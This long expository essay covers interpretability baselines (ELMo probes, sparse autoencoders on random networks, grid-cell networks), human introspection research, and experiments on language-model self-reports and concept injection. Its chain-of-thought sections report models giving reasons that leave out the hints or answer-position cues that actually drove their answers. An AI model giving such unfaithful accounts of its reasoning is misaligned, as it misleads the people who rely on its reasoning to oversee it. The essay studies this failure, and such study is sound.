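They studied ELMo, an early language model, and probes that label each word with its part of speech, using 45 possible tags. For comparison they built a control task. Each word in the vocabulary received a tag at random and kept it wherever it appeared, so "table" might count as a verb in every sentence and "run" as an adjective. These labels have nothing to do with grammar. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its arbitrary tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

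selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, with a small neural network that had one hidden layer. The linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly with the real tags and 71.2% with the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 percentage points. The small network labelled 97.3% and 92.8% correctly, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because it memorised the random tags so well, its high accuracy on the real tags provided little evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the real tags.

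They also ran the probes on a version of ELMo that kept its trained representations of individual words but had random weights in the layers that combine each word with its context.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
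| Untrained context layers | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Probes scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on the untrained layers, so the high accuracy alone doesn't show that the second layer had learned much grammar. Selectivity is more than ten points higher for the second layer, because a probe on the untrained layers can easily recognise individual words, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech. The identity of each word is harder to recover from ELMo's second layer, so the probe's success there must depend more on something the layer computed.

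The untrained layers did much worse on a task that depends on sentence structure. The probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the noun that an adjective describes. It was right 79.9 per cent of the time with the untrained layers and 89.7 per cent with ELMo's first layer. The gap is reasonable evidence that training taught ELMo something about syntax.

Some papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the task unnatural. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. Its own probe, which queries a language model with a prompt, scored 74.48 per cent on a control task. Judged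 by selectivity, it would be the worst probe in that study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels using the activations, which avoids tuning the probe by hand.

Selectivity is also easy to over-interpret. A high value can show that the information was there to be read, but not which part of the training put it there. The untrained layers had a selectivity of 20.6, far higher than the small neural network achieved on the trained ones, probably because the word representations beneath the untrained layers had been trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, nevertheless takes high selectivity to indicate that a network genuinely encodes the property.

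Researchers still use control probes, and now tailor them to the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success if patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

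### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers train a probe to find something they have already named. A sparse autoencoder instead produces thousands of unnamed features, which people or language models then describe. A feature that fits its description well can look like a discovery about the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether networks with random weights also appear to contain such features.

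They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by a random number, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights
- a model randomised in the same way, except for the weights that convert words to numbers and back
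- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

Heap and colleagues picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. For each feature, a large language model read passages in which the feature was active and described what the feature responded to. The language model then saw passages with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those words, which should be easy if the description is accurate.

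The randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively badly, but the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, their scores overlapped, and the noise control scored close to chance. A high average score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

The features themselves were different. In the model before training, one feature responded to the word "trainers", whether the text concerned tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. In a fully randomised model, one responded to "Stark" in the names of an orchestra from Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark. The language model described that feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which suggests that automatic descriptions can easily include a theme when the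 examples share only a string of letters.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference by the entropy of the words that activated each feature. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, since features in the noise control responded to many different words but had descriptions that explained almost nothing. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions. Heap and colleagues regard the measure as preliminary and don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

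The similar scores are less surprising given how language is structured. Most words are rare, so a text already contains only a few words from a very large vocabulary, and sparse autoencoders are designed to find this kind of structure. Multiplying by random weights largely preserves it, and Heap and colleagues' small simulations suggest that random networks may even strengthen it. In chess, where useful concepts need not be rare, an earlier study found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

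A feature for a single word should therefore not be surprising. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is also weak evidence of learning, because neurons in random networks may do the same. But the features for smallness that Anthropic found in Claude would be hard to explain by random weights, which would not be expected to make the English, French and Chinese words for "small" activate the same feature.

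### Randomising the autoencoder

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the autoencoder normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used a trained language model, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, and restricted what the autoencoder could learn about it. In one version, the feature directions were random and never changed. In another, they could change but had to stay close to their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature.

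If the usual tests detect real features, a normal autoencoder should easily beat these versions. In the main comparison, descriptions matched the normal autoencoder's features with a score of 0.90, against 0.87 for the restricted autoencoder. When researchers used the single best feature to detect a concept, such as the language of a text, the scores were 0.72 and 0.69. The autoencoders had tens of thousands of features, so some would match almost any concept by chance.

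The result for interventions is more troubling, because researchers often treat an intervention as the decisive test. Korznikov and colleagues used a benchmark in which a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The normal autoencoder scored 0.72 and the restricted one 0.73. Anthropic's replacement of Texas features with California features was a similar experiment, but it used a type of tool that Korznikov and colleagues did not test, and they don't claim that their numbers apply to it. Still, their result means that a successful edit doesn't prove that the network itself uses the features involved in the edit.

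The restrictions behind the headline figures were milder than they sound. The version that matched the normal autoencoder most closely let directions drift, provided their cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at or above 0.8. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some quite different direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space of over 2,000 dimensions. With completely frozen directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. When the researchers fixed what activated each feature, only about 30 per cent of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. So training the autoencoder does help, but the standard scores exaggerate how much a good result reveals.

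Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones autoencoders recovered. Under realistic conditions, with some features far more common than others, three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features while accounting for 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. A researcher could therefore reconstruct a network's activations fairly well and still have a misleading list of what they represent. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

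### Grid cells

In all of these cases, the baseline was an untrained network or a restricted tool. The dispute over grid cells required comparing networks that had all learned the same task under different conditions. The finding was also surprising in an unusual way, because the network seemed remarkably similar to a brain.

Grid cells are neurons that fire when a rodent reaches any of a set of places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Neuroscientists associate these cells with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements, as a person might when crossing a dark room. In 2018, Banino and colleagues trained a network to predict an agent's position from its movement and head direction. As *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) recounts, units in the network fired in patterns that looked just like those of grid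 cells. A natural conclusion was that anything that learns path integration will develop hexagonal grids, which would help explain why brains have them.

Early results suggested that the details of training mattered. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a similar network produced hexagonal patterns only when each training step changed the weights slightly and a strict limit prevented large changes. Larger steps led to square patterns. The paper also reports grid cells in a network that had no memory and navigated by vision alone, so path integration could not be the only way they arise.

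In *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested the conclusion by training networks on path integration with many different settings. The networks almost always learned to track their position, but Schaeffer and colleagues report that they almost never developed grids unless the researchers chose and tuned a particular training target, the activity of simulated place cells (neurons that each respond to one location). Grids appeared when each simulated cell's response had a central peak surrounded by a dip and the responses had similar widths across cells. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the hexagons came from choices made with the desired result in mind.

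*A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) had already explained mathematically why such patterns form. A peak surrounded by a dip favours patterns with one particular spacing. Stripes, squares and hexagons can all have that spacing, but preventing firing rates from falling below zero, as in real neurons, favours hexagons. Their reply to the criticism, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, disputed that grids were as fragile as Schaeffer's team had claimed and argued that the new simulations had to be read alongside this theory. If a theory specifies when grids should appear, their absence under other conditions doesn't count against it.

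Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) repeated in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that researchers had inserted the grids separately from the navigation task. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, the same group argued that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

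The two results are compatible. Schaeffer's team showed that learning path integration is not enough to produce grids, because many networks learned it without developing them. Sorscher's team showed that grids emerge predictably under certain further conditions, so they are not a fluke of one training run. The remaining dispute is whether those conditions are reasonable assumptions about a brain or were chosen because they produce grids. Non-negative firing rates are easy to defend biologically, but the shape and uniform width of the simulated place cells are harder, and Schaeffer's team doubts that they are realistic.

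Later models suggest that path integration still has a role. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about why grid cells exist, networks can develop hexagonal patterns just by representing position efficiently, but the patterns of different cells then point in different directions. Adding path integration lines them up, as in animals. The review describes several kinds of network that develop aligned grid cells when trained this way. It also notes that nobody has reported finding in these networks the mechanism that hand-built models use to update position, which relies on cells that combine the grid pattern with another signal.

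The 2018 result was surprising because the network's likeness to a rodent's brain seemed to reveal something about navigation in general. The sweeps showed that much of this likeness depended on a training target that researchers had designed when they already knew what grid cells looked like. An untrained network would probably have shown no hexagons, so comparing against one would have made the original conclusion look safer than it was.

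### What different baselines can rule out

The choice of baseline therefore matters as much as having one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several baselines, each suited to a different question, and the experiments on ELMo, Pythia and grid cells use others.

| Baseline | If it gives the same finding |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The finding reflects the input or the network's design |
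| Random weights above trained word representations | The later layers' training was not needed |
| One group of layers re-randomised | The finding does not depend on what those layers learned |
| Random or shuffled labels | The probe can produce the result without the property in question |
| A partly trained network | The finding appears before training is complete |
| The same task with other training choices | Those particular choices were not needed |

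A finding that appears in a random network is probably an artefact (first row), whereas one that appears in many networks that learned the same task in different ways is more likely to reflect the task (last row). Hexagonal grids were a real product of training, but they did not appear in many of the networks in Schaeffer's sweeps.

A finding that passes these checks may still have the wrong explanation. Large networks often contain several pathways that could each produce the same answer, so researchers can remove one and see no change in behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this redundancy is a deeper problem than false positives, because several incompatible accounts of a network can fit the same experiments equally well. Better baselines won't show which account is right, so researchers need interventions for which the accounts predict different results.

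Baselines also can't show whether a network does something the way people do. A network with random weights can't add 36 and 59, so the two parallel computations in Claude must depend at least partly on training, but this doesn't show how people add the same numbers. In the grid-cell dispute, training more networks could show only what produced the hexagons. To judge how closely the networks resembled brains, both teams had to compare them with animals, and they emphasised different results. Schaeffer's team reported that the artificial units lacked key properties of biological grid cells. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues found, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, that trained networks fitted neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models.

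## What people and models can report about their own thinking

Many people compare a network with human thought by drawing on what they notice about their own minds, as did the forum reader who recognised Claude's way of adding 36 and 59. The reader's remark was a self-report, an account by a person or a model of how they reached an answer. Models' self-reports are sometimes false. For example, when asked how it adds, Claude describes carrying the one, which is not the method it uses. Whether such failures set models apart from people depends on how accurate human self-reports are, and psychologists have disagreed about that for decades.

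### People who misname the causes of their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known case against human self-reports. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

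In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising related pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had said "Tide", students replied that it was the best-known brand, their mother used it or they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all the students could still recite them. When the researchers suggested that the pairs had affected their answers, about a third agreed that this was probably so.

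Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier wandered past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a weight twirling on a cord, a hint Maier knew to be useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the real one had helped.

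Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for the cause of a response judge which causes are plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than inspecting the process that produced the response. If that is right, an outsider who knows the same theories should identify the causes just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction by asking women to read a long application for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers gave the applicant four ratings and said how each fact had affected each one. Other women, the observers, guessed the effects from one-line descriptions of the facts, without seeing the application.

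The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rating | Readers' reports and the actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everybody knows that good academic credentials ought to count. The observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a correct report as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess, a standard that is also useful for models.

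The study is less decisive than its correlations suggest. Each correlation rests on five points, one for each fact, and each point is an average over many readers. An average can't show whether a particular reader who disliked the applicant because of the coffee knew that was the reason.

Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the frequency of errors in their studies doesn't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Both were professional psychologists, but they predicted the results about as badly as their participants explained them. Most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they had thought irrelevant did affect people.

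People can change their minds without realizing it. In a study by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, high-school students discussed busing pupils for racial integration. A well-prepared confederate of the researchers argued against whatever view the group held. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it, and on average they remembered opposing it all along, although they knew that the researchers had their original answers.

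### Choice blindness and split-brain patients

A person who prefers a detergent may really like the box, so the reasons people gave in these studies might be partly true. That is less likely in two other lines of research.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an experiment on what they called choice blindness. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants did not notice most of the swaps and explained choices they had not made. Some of the reasons they gave applied only to the face they had rejected.

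The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In a famous test, the left half of one patient's brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. Asked to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right half controlled. The half that controlled his speech had not seen the snow, and he explained that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

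Psychologists call a person's explanation of their own behaviour confabulation when it is sincere but wrong about the causes. Researchers also apply the word to language models, but there it can describe only the form of the answer, because nobody has established that a model is sincere about anything.

Split-brain patients' explanations show that a person can give a fluent reason without any access to the real one. These patients are rare and their brains are unusual, so their explanations don't show how often people with intact brains do the same. Choice blindness shows that ordinary people sometimes do, but it concerns quick choices between strangers' faces, and people might be harder to fool about a choice of career.

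### When human reports are accurate

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan, and that they often know the intermediate results of their thinking. One acquaintance, asked how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He may well have been right about that step, but he couldn't say how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

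Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended verbal reports as scientific data, based a theory on a similar distinction. They argued that people can reliably report information while it is in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud during a multiplication can say "carry the two" as they do it. If they are asked afterwards "Why did you choose that one?", the question may be about something they never attended to, and then they have to infer an answer. On this view, many of Nisbett and Wilson's participants failed because they had to answer this kind of question, which people answer least reliably.

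Other critics doubt that the influences were as hidden as they seem. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people inspected the stockings from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later ones. A shopper who compares each pair with the last, and keeps the newer one unless it seems worse, will tend to end up with the right-most pair, but position affects that choice only through comparisons of quality. "It seemed the best" is then a fair description of the shopper's thinking, although the stockings were identical. Ben Newell and David Shanks made a version of this objection in their 2014 review of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions. The detergent study has a simpler weakness. If related word pairs raise an answer's frequency from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of the people who gave the answer would have given it anyway, so they had no influence to report.

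There is also direct evidence that people's self-reports can be accurate. Researchers can analyse many of a person's choices to estimate how much weight the person gives to each attribute of an option, such as a flat's size or natural light, and then compare these estimates with the weights the person reports. An early review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies for clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all of the studies in that review found at least some agreement. More recently, Adam Morris and colleagues found correlations of up to about 0.80 between reported and estimated weights. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes the 0.80 figure as the highest such correlation on record.

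These results are compatible because they involve different kinds of causes. People report the causes of their choices fairly well when those causes are attributes of the options and they have reason to think about them. They do badly when the cause is something like an option's position or a stray word, which hardly anyone regards as a reason for choosing. We should therefore ask models and people about the same kind of cause before calling a model's self-knowledge better or worse than a person's.

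### Decision weights in language models

Plunkett and colleagues, who include Morris, gave language models much the same task. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always buying a flat. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character chose whichever option had the higher value of

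w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where the x's are the option's attributes on a common scale and the w's are the character's weights. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples contained the choices but never the weights.

The models learned the preferences well. Weights estimated from 5,000 new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then asked each model to imagine making one of these decisions and to report how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They did this in separate conversations, so the model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

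The researchers put the same questions to the original models, before fine-tuning. These models' answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' weights. The original models served as observers in Nisbett and Wilson's sense, since they had the same general knowledge but not the new preferences. Common sense could not help them guess those preferences, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Unlike the readers of the job application, the fine-tuned models described what influenced their choices more accurately than observers did.

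A second round of training, on examples of correct reports for half of the characters, raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. That is close to the best human figure, but the tasks differed because people were describing their own preferences, while the models were describing random ones they had just learned for fictional characters.

The training also improved reports about new characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model presumably uses common knowledge to judge what Jean Valjean would want from a breakfast cereal. Another model might therefore have guessed the preference weights quite well.

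Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning a model to choose as if ceiling height mattered might also make it more likely to state that ceiling height matters, without the model examining how it chooses. It is unclear how often people examine their own choices when they explain them. Someone who has always preferred quiet streets can say so without examining how they made today's choice.

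### Written reasoning that leaves out the cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. The text reads like a person thinking aloud, and researchers call it faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They can test this as Nisbett and Wilson tested people, by adding something that influences the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

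*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes an early result from Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models could use written reasoning to rationalise answers that came from superficial cues. In one version, the correct answer to every example question was option (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the next question and to argue for it on its merits, without mentioning the pattern. As with the stockings, position affected the choice but the explanation was about quality.

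Later tests used models trained to reason at length. Researchers typically ask a model the same question twice, once with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, found that it often didn't. Another study found that three reasoning models acknowledged the hint substantially more often than comparable models without such training. But *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that this study used only one set of questions and one type of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

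A planted hint is an artificial influence, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without one. It used pairs of yes-or-no questions that should get opposite answers, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and supported it with a different argument each time. They must have built at least one of those arguments to suit the answer. Models that reason at length were also more faithful in this test, but not entirely.

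Leaving out a cause is a milder failure than denying it. The shoppers failed to mention position and then rejected it when the interviewer brought it up. Hint tests usually examine only what a model volunteers, which, as Plunkett and colleagues note, is different from what it can report if asked. The students who remembered the word pairs almost never offered them as a reason, but a third accepted them when asked directly. A model might also acknowledge a hint if asked, although that answer could be a plausible guess too.

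Written reasoning also differs from the shoppers' explanations in that it comes before the answer and can help produce it. To test whether it does, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. The models could often still reach the correct answer. In those cases, the answer probably didn't depend on the written steps, or at least not on them alone. If changing the text changes the answer, the reasoning contributed to the computation, but it may still omit something else that influenced the answer. These tests only compare outputs, so checking whether the words match what happens inside the network requires methods that examine or alter the activations.

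### Asking a model about an injected thought

Anthropic introduced a test of that kind in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). The technique is a form of steering called concept injection, and Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes it in detail. The researcher records a model's activations for text that involves some concept, such as writing in capital letters, and subtracts its activations for comparable text without it. The difference is a pattern that represents the concept. The researcher then adds this pattern to the activations at one layer during an unrelated conversation:

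new activations = old activations + strength × concept pattern.

Researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" and that they do so on half the trials. They then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. When they injected the capital-letters pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting.

Naming the concept is not very impressive, because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" anyway. Detecting the injection is harder to explain this way, because the pattern for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of being tampered with, and the model reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false alarms.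 Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed. He also warns that a model may embellish a correct report. For instance, Opus 4.1 described the thought about shouting as overly intense, and nothing in the experiment could confirm that detail.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He put an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted it as intentional. This suggests that the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations and not just on the text of the conversation. The people in the face experiment usually accepted the switched photograph without any such interference, but this isn't evidence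 that Claude knows itself better than people do, since a stray "bread" is more conspicuous than a swap between two similar faces.

### Detection and false alarms

A detection rate is meaningful only alongside a false-alarm rate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both with 500 concepts, mainly in Google's Gemma3-27B. In the table, "post-training" means the training that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant.

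| Version of Gemma3-27B | Reports a thought after an injection | Reports a thought without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After post-training, weaker injection | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, stronger injection | about 39% | 0% |
| With refusals suppressed, weaker injection | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first and third rows have nearly the same detection rate, but a "yes" means something quite different in each. Before post-training, a "yes" carried no information, because it was no more likely after an injection than without one. In the finished assistant, a "yes" was strong evidence of an injection, while a "no" was much weaker evidence against one. If half the trials contain an injection and the model misses 61 per cent of them, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection from 50 to only about 38 per cent.

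The last row concerns a pattern of activation that makes assistants refuse requests. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts, and that these denials hide real detections. When they removed the refusal pattern, detection rose nearly sixfold, with some false alarms. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found something similar in a Qwen model (*Latent Introspection*, 2026). The model reported injections into an earlier part of the conversation only 0.3 per cent of the time, although its middle layers contained clear signs of them. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the figure to 39.9 per cent, with only a 0.6 per cent increase in false alarms.

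Injections might simply push a model towards answering "yes". Macar and colleagues tested the simplest version of this objection, in which a single direction in the activations stands for "yes". If that were so, a pattern and its exact opposite could not both lead to a reported detection, because one of them would push towards "no". The researchers injected the difference between two concepts, and then the same difference reversed. Among pairs of concepts that the model was good at detecting, both versions led to detections 23.3 per cent of the time.

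They also traced part of the mechanism. Certain features in later layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" by default. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values after an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they injected nothing but set the gates to the values an injection would have produced, the model reported a thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. The only similarity between these reports and those of a person whose memory of events has been altered is that both are false. The cause of the model's false reports is known exactly, whereas the cause of a shopper's report about choosing stockings never is.

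Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, are more doubtful about what the models detect. They tested two larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6 to 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3 per cent of Llama's. If the models could partly perceive the concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, as "cake" is to "bread". Lederman and Mahowald found no such relation and concluded that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

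Their controls give further grounds for caution. At many layers, injections made Qwen about as likely to report an injected thought in a different model as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time, and 16.3 per cent of its coherent answers agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than it made these absurd claims, so some of its reports seem to reflect real detection. There were no false alarms without an injection, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, and zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 per cent.

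### Similar failures with different causes

Lederman and Mahowald liken their result to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people fill in an explanation after the event. The analogy fits the filling in, but people and models differ in what they get right to begin with. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people usually know the contents of their minds but are mistaken about the causes, whereas the models in the injection experiments seem to detect that something has interfered with them but misidentify the content. The answer "apple" is also closer to a default word than to a plausible explanation borrowed from a shared theory. When simply asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent.

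Rationalising a biased answer is a better match. The shopper and the model that favours option (A) both leave out the position and give reasons that sound respectable. Those reasons may also have a similar source, since Nisbett and Wilson thought that people draw on explanations supplied by their culture, and a language model learns from text in which people give those explanations. But the explanations are about people, so a model that applies them to itself could be wrong in cases where a person would happen to be right.

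Denials are harder to compare. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of research on people, separates motives for not knowing something about oneself, such as repression, from limits on access unrelated to motive. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Training a model to refuse can lead it to deny an injected thought. Both kinds of denial may understate what the person or model could report, but their causes differ, and a refusal pattern is far easier to remove than embarrassment.

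A false report doesn't by itself show that a network is strange, only that its description doesn't match its mechanism. A model could use the ordinary method of adding in columns and carrying the one, as schoolchildren do, but report that it looked the answer up in a table. Another model's method would be strange if it represented numbers on circles, even if suitable training enabled it to describe them accurately.

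A false self-report can still surprise someone who assumed that software can always account for its own operations, or who took fluent reasoning to be a record of the computation. It would surprise a reader of Nisbett and Wilson less. Their work is also a reason to be careful with the forum remark about adding 36 and 59. People can often report intermediate results, so the commenter may well have noticed a rough total and a last digit, but people are bad at explaining how they arrived at such results.

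## How networks add numbers, compared with how people do

We can't tell whether people add the way Claude does just by asking them how they add. But psychologists have other evidence about mental arithmetic, and researchers have traced addition inside several networks.

### 36 + 59 inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "calc: 36+59=" and recorded which features were active at the equals sign, where the model produces its answer. To find out what each feature responded to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a grid of these sums, a feature for the size of the total appears as a diagonal stripe, and a feature for last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

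The computation then runs as follows:

1. Some features register roughly how large each number is, and others register its last digit.
2. On the rough path, a feature for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" becomes active. It activates a feature for totals near 92.
3. On the exact path, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" becomes active. It activates a feature for totals that end in 5.
4. Both paths feed into features for totals that end in 95, and the model answers 95.

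The estimate of 92 is wrong, but it only has to be within about five of the answer, because 95 is the only number that close to 92 ending in 5. In the school method, the carried 1 turns the tens digit from 8 into 9. The model needs no step for carrying, because its estimate already reflects the full size of both numbers.

The network can't detect in one step that a total ends in 5, so it first needs features that recognise particular pairs of endings. A feature adds a contribution from the first number to one from the second, and becomes active if the result passes a threshold. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those sums must activate it too, although neither makes 5. The researchers call the step that recognises pairs a lookup table, and compare it to the table of one-digit sums that many people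 know by heart.

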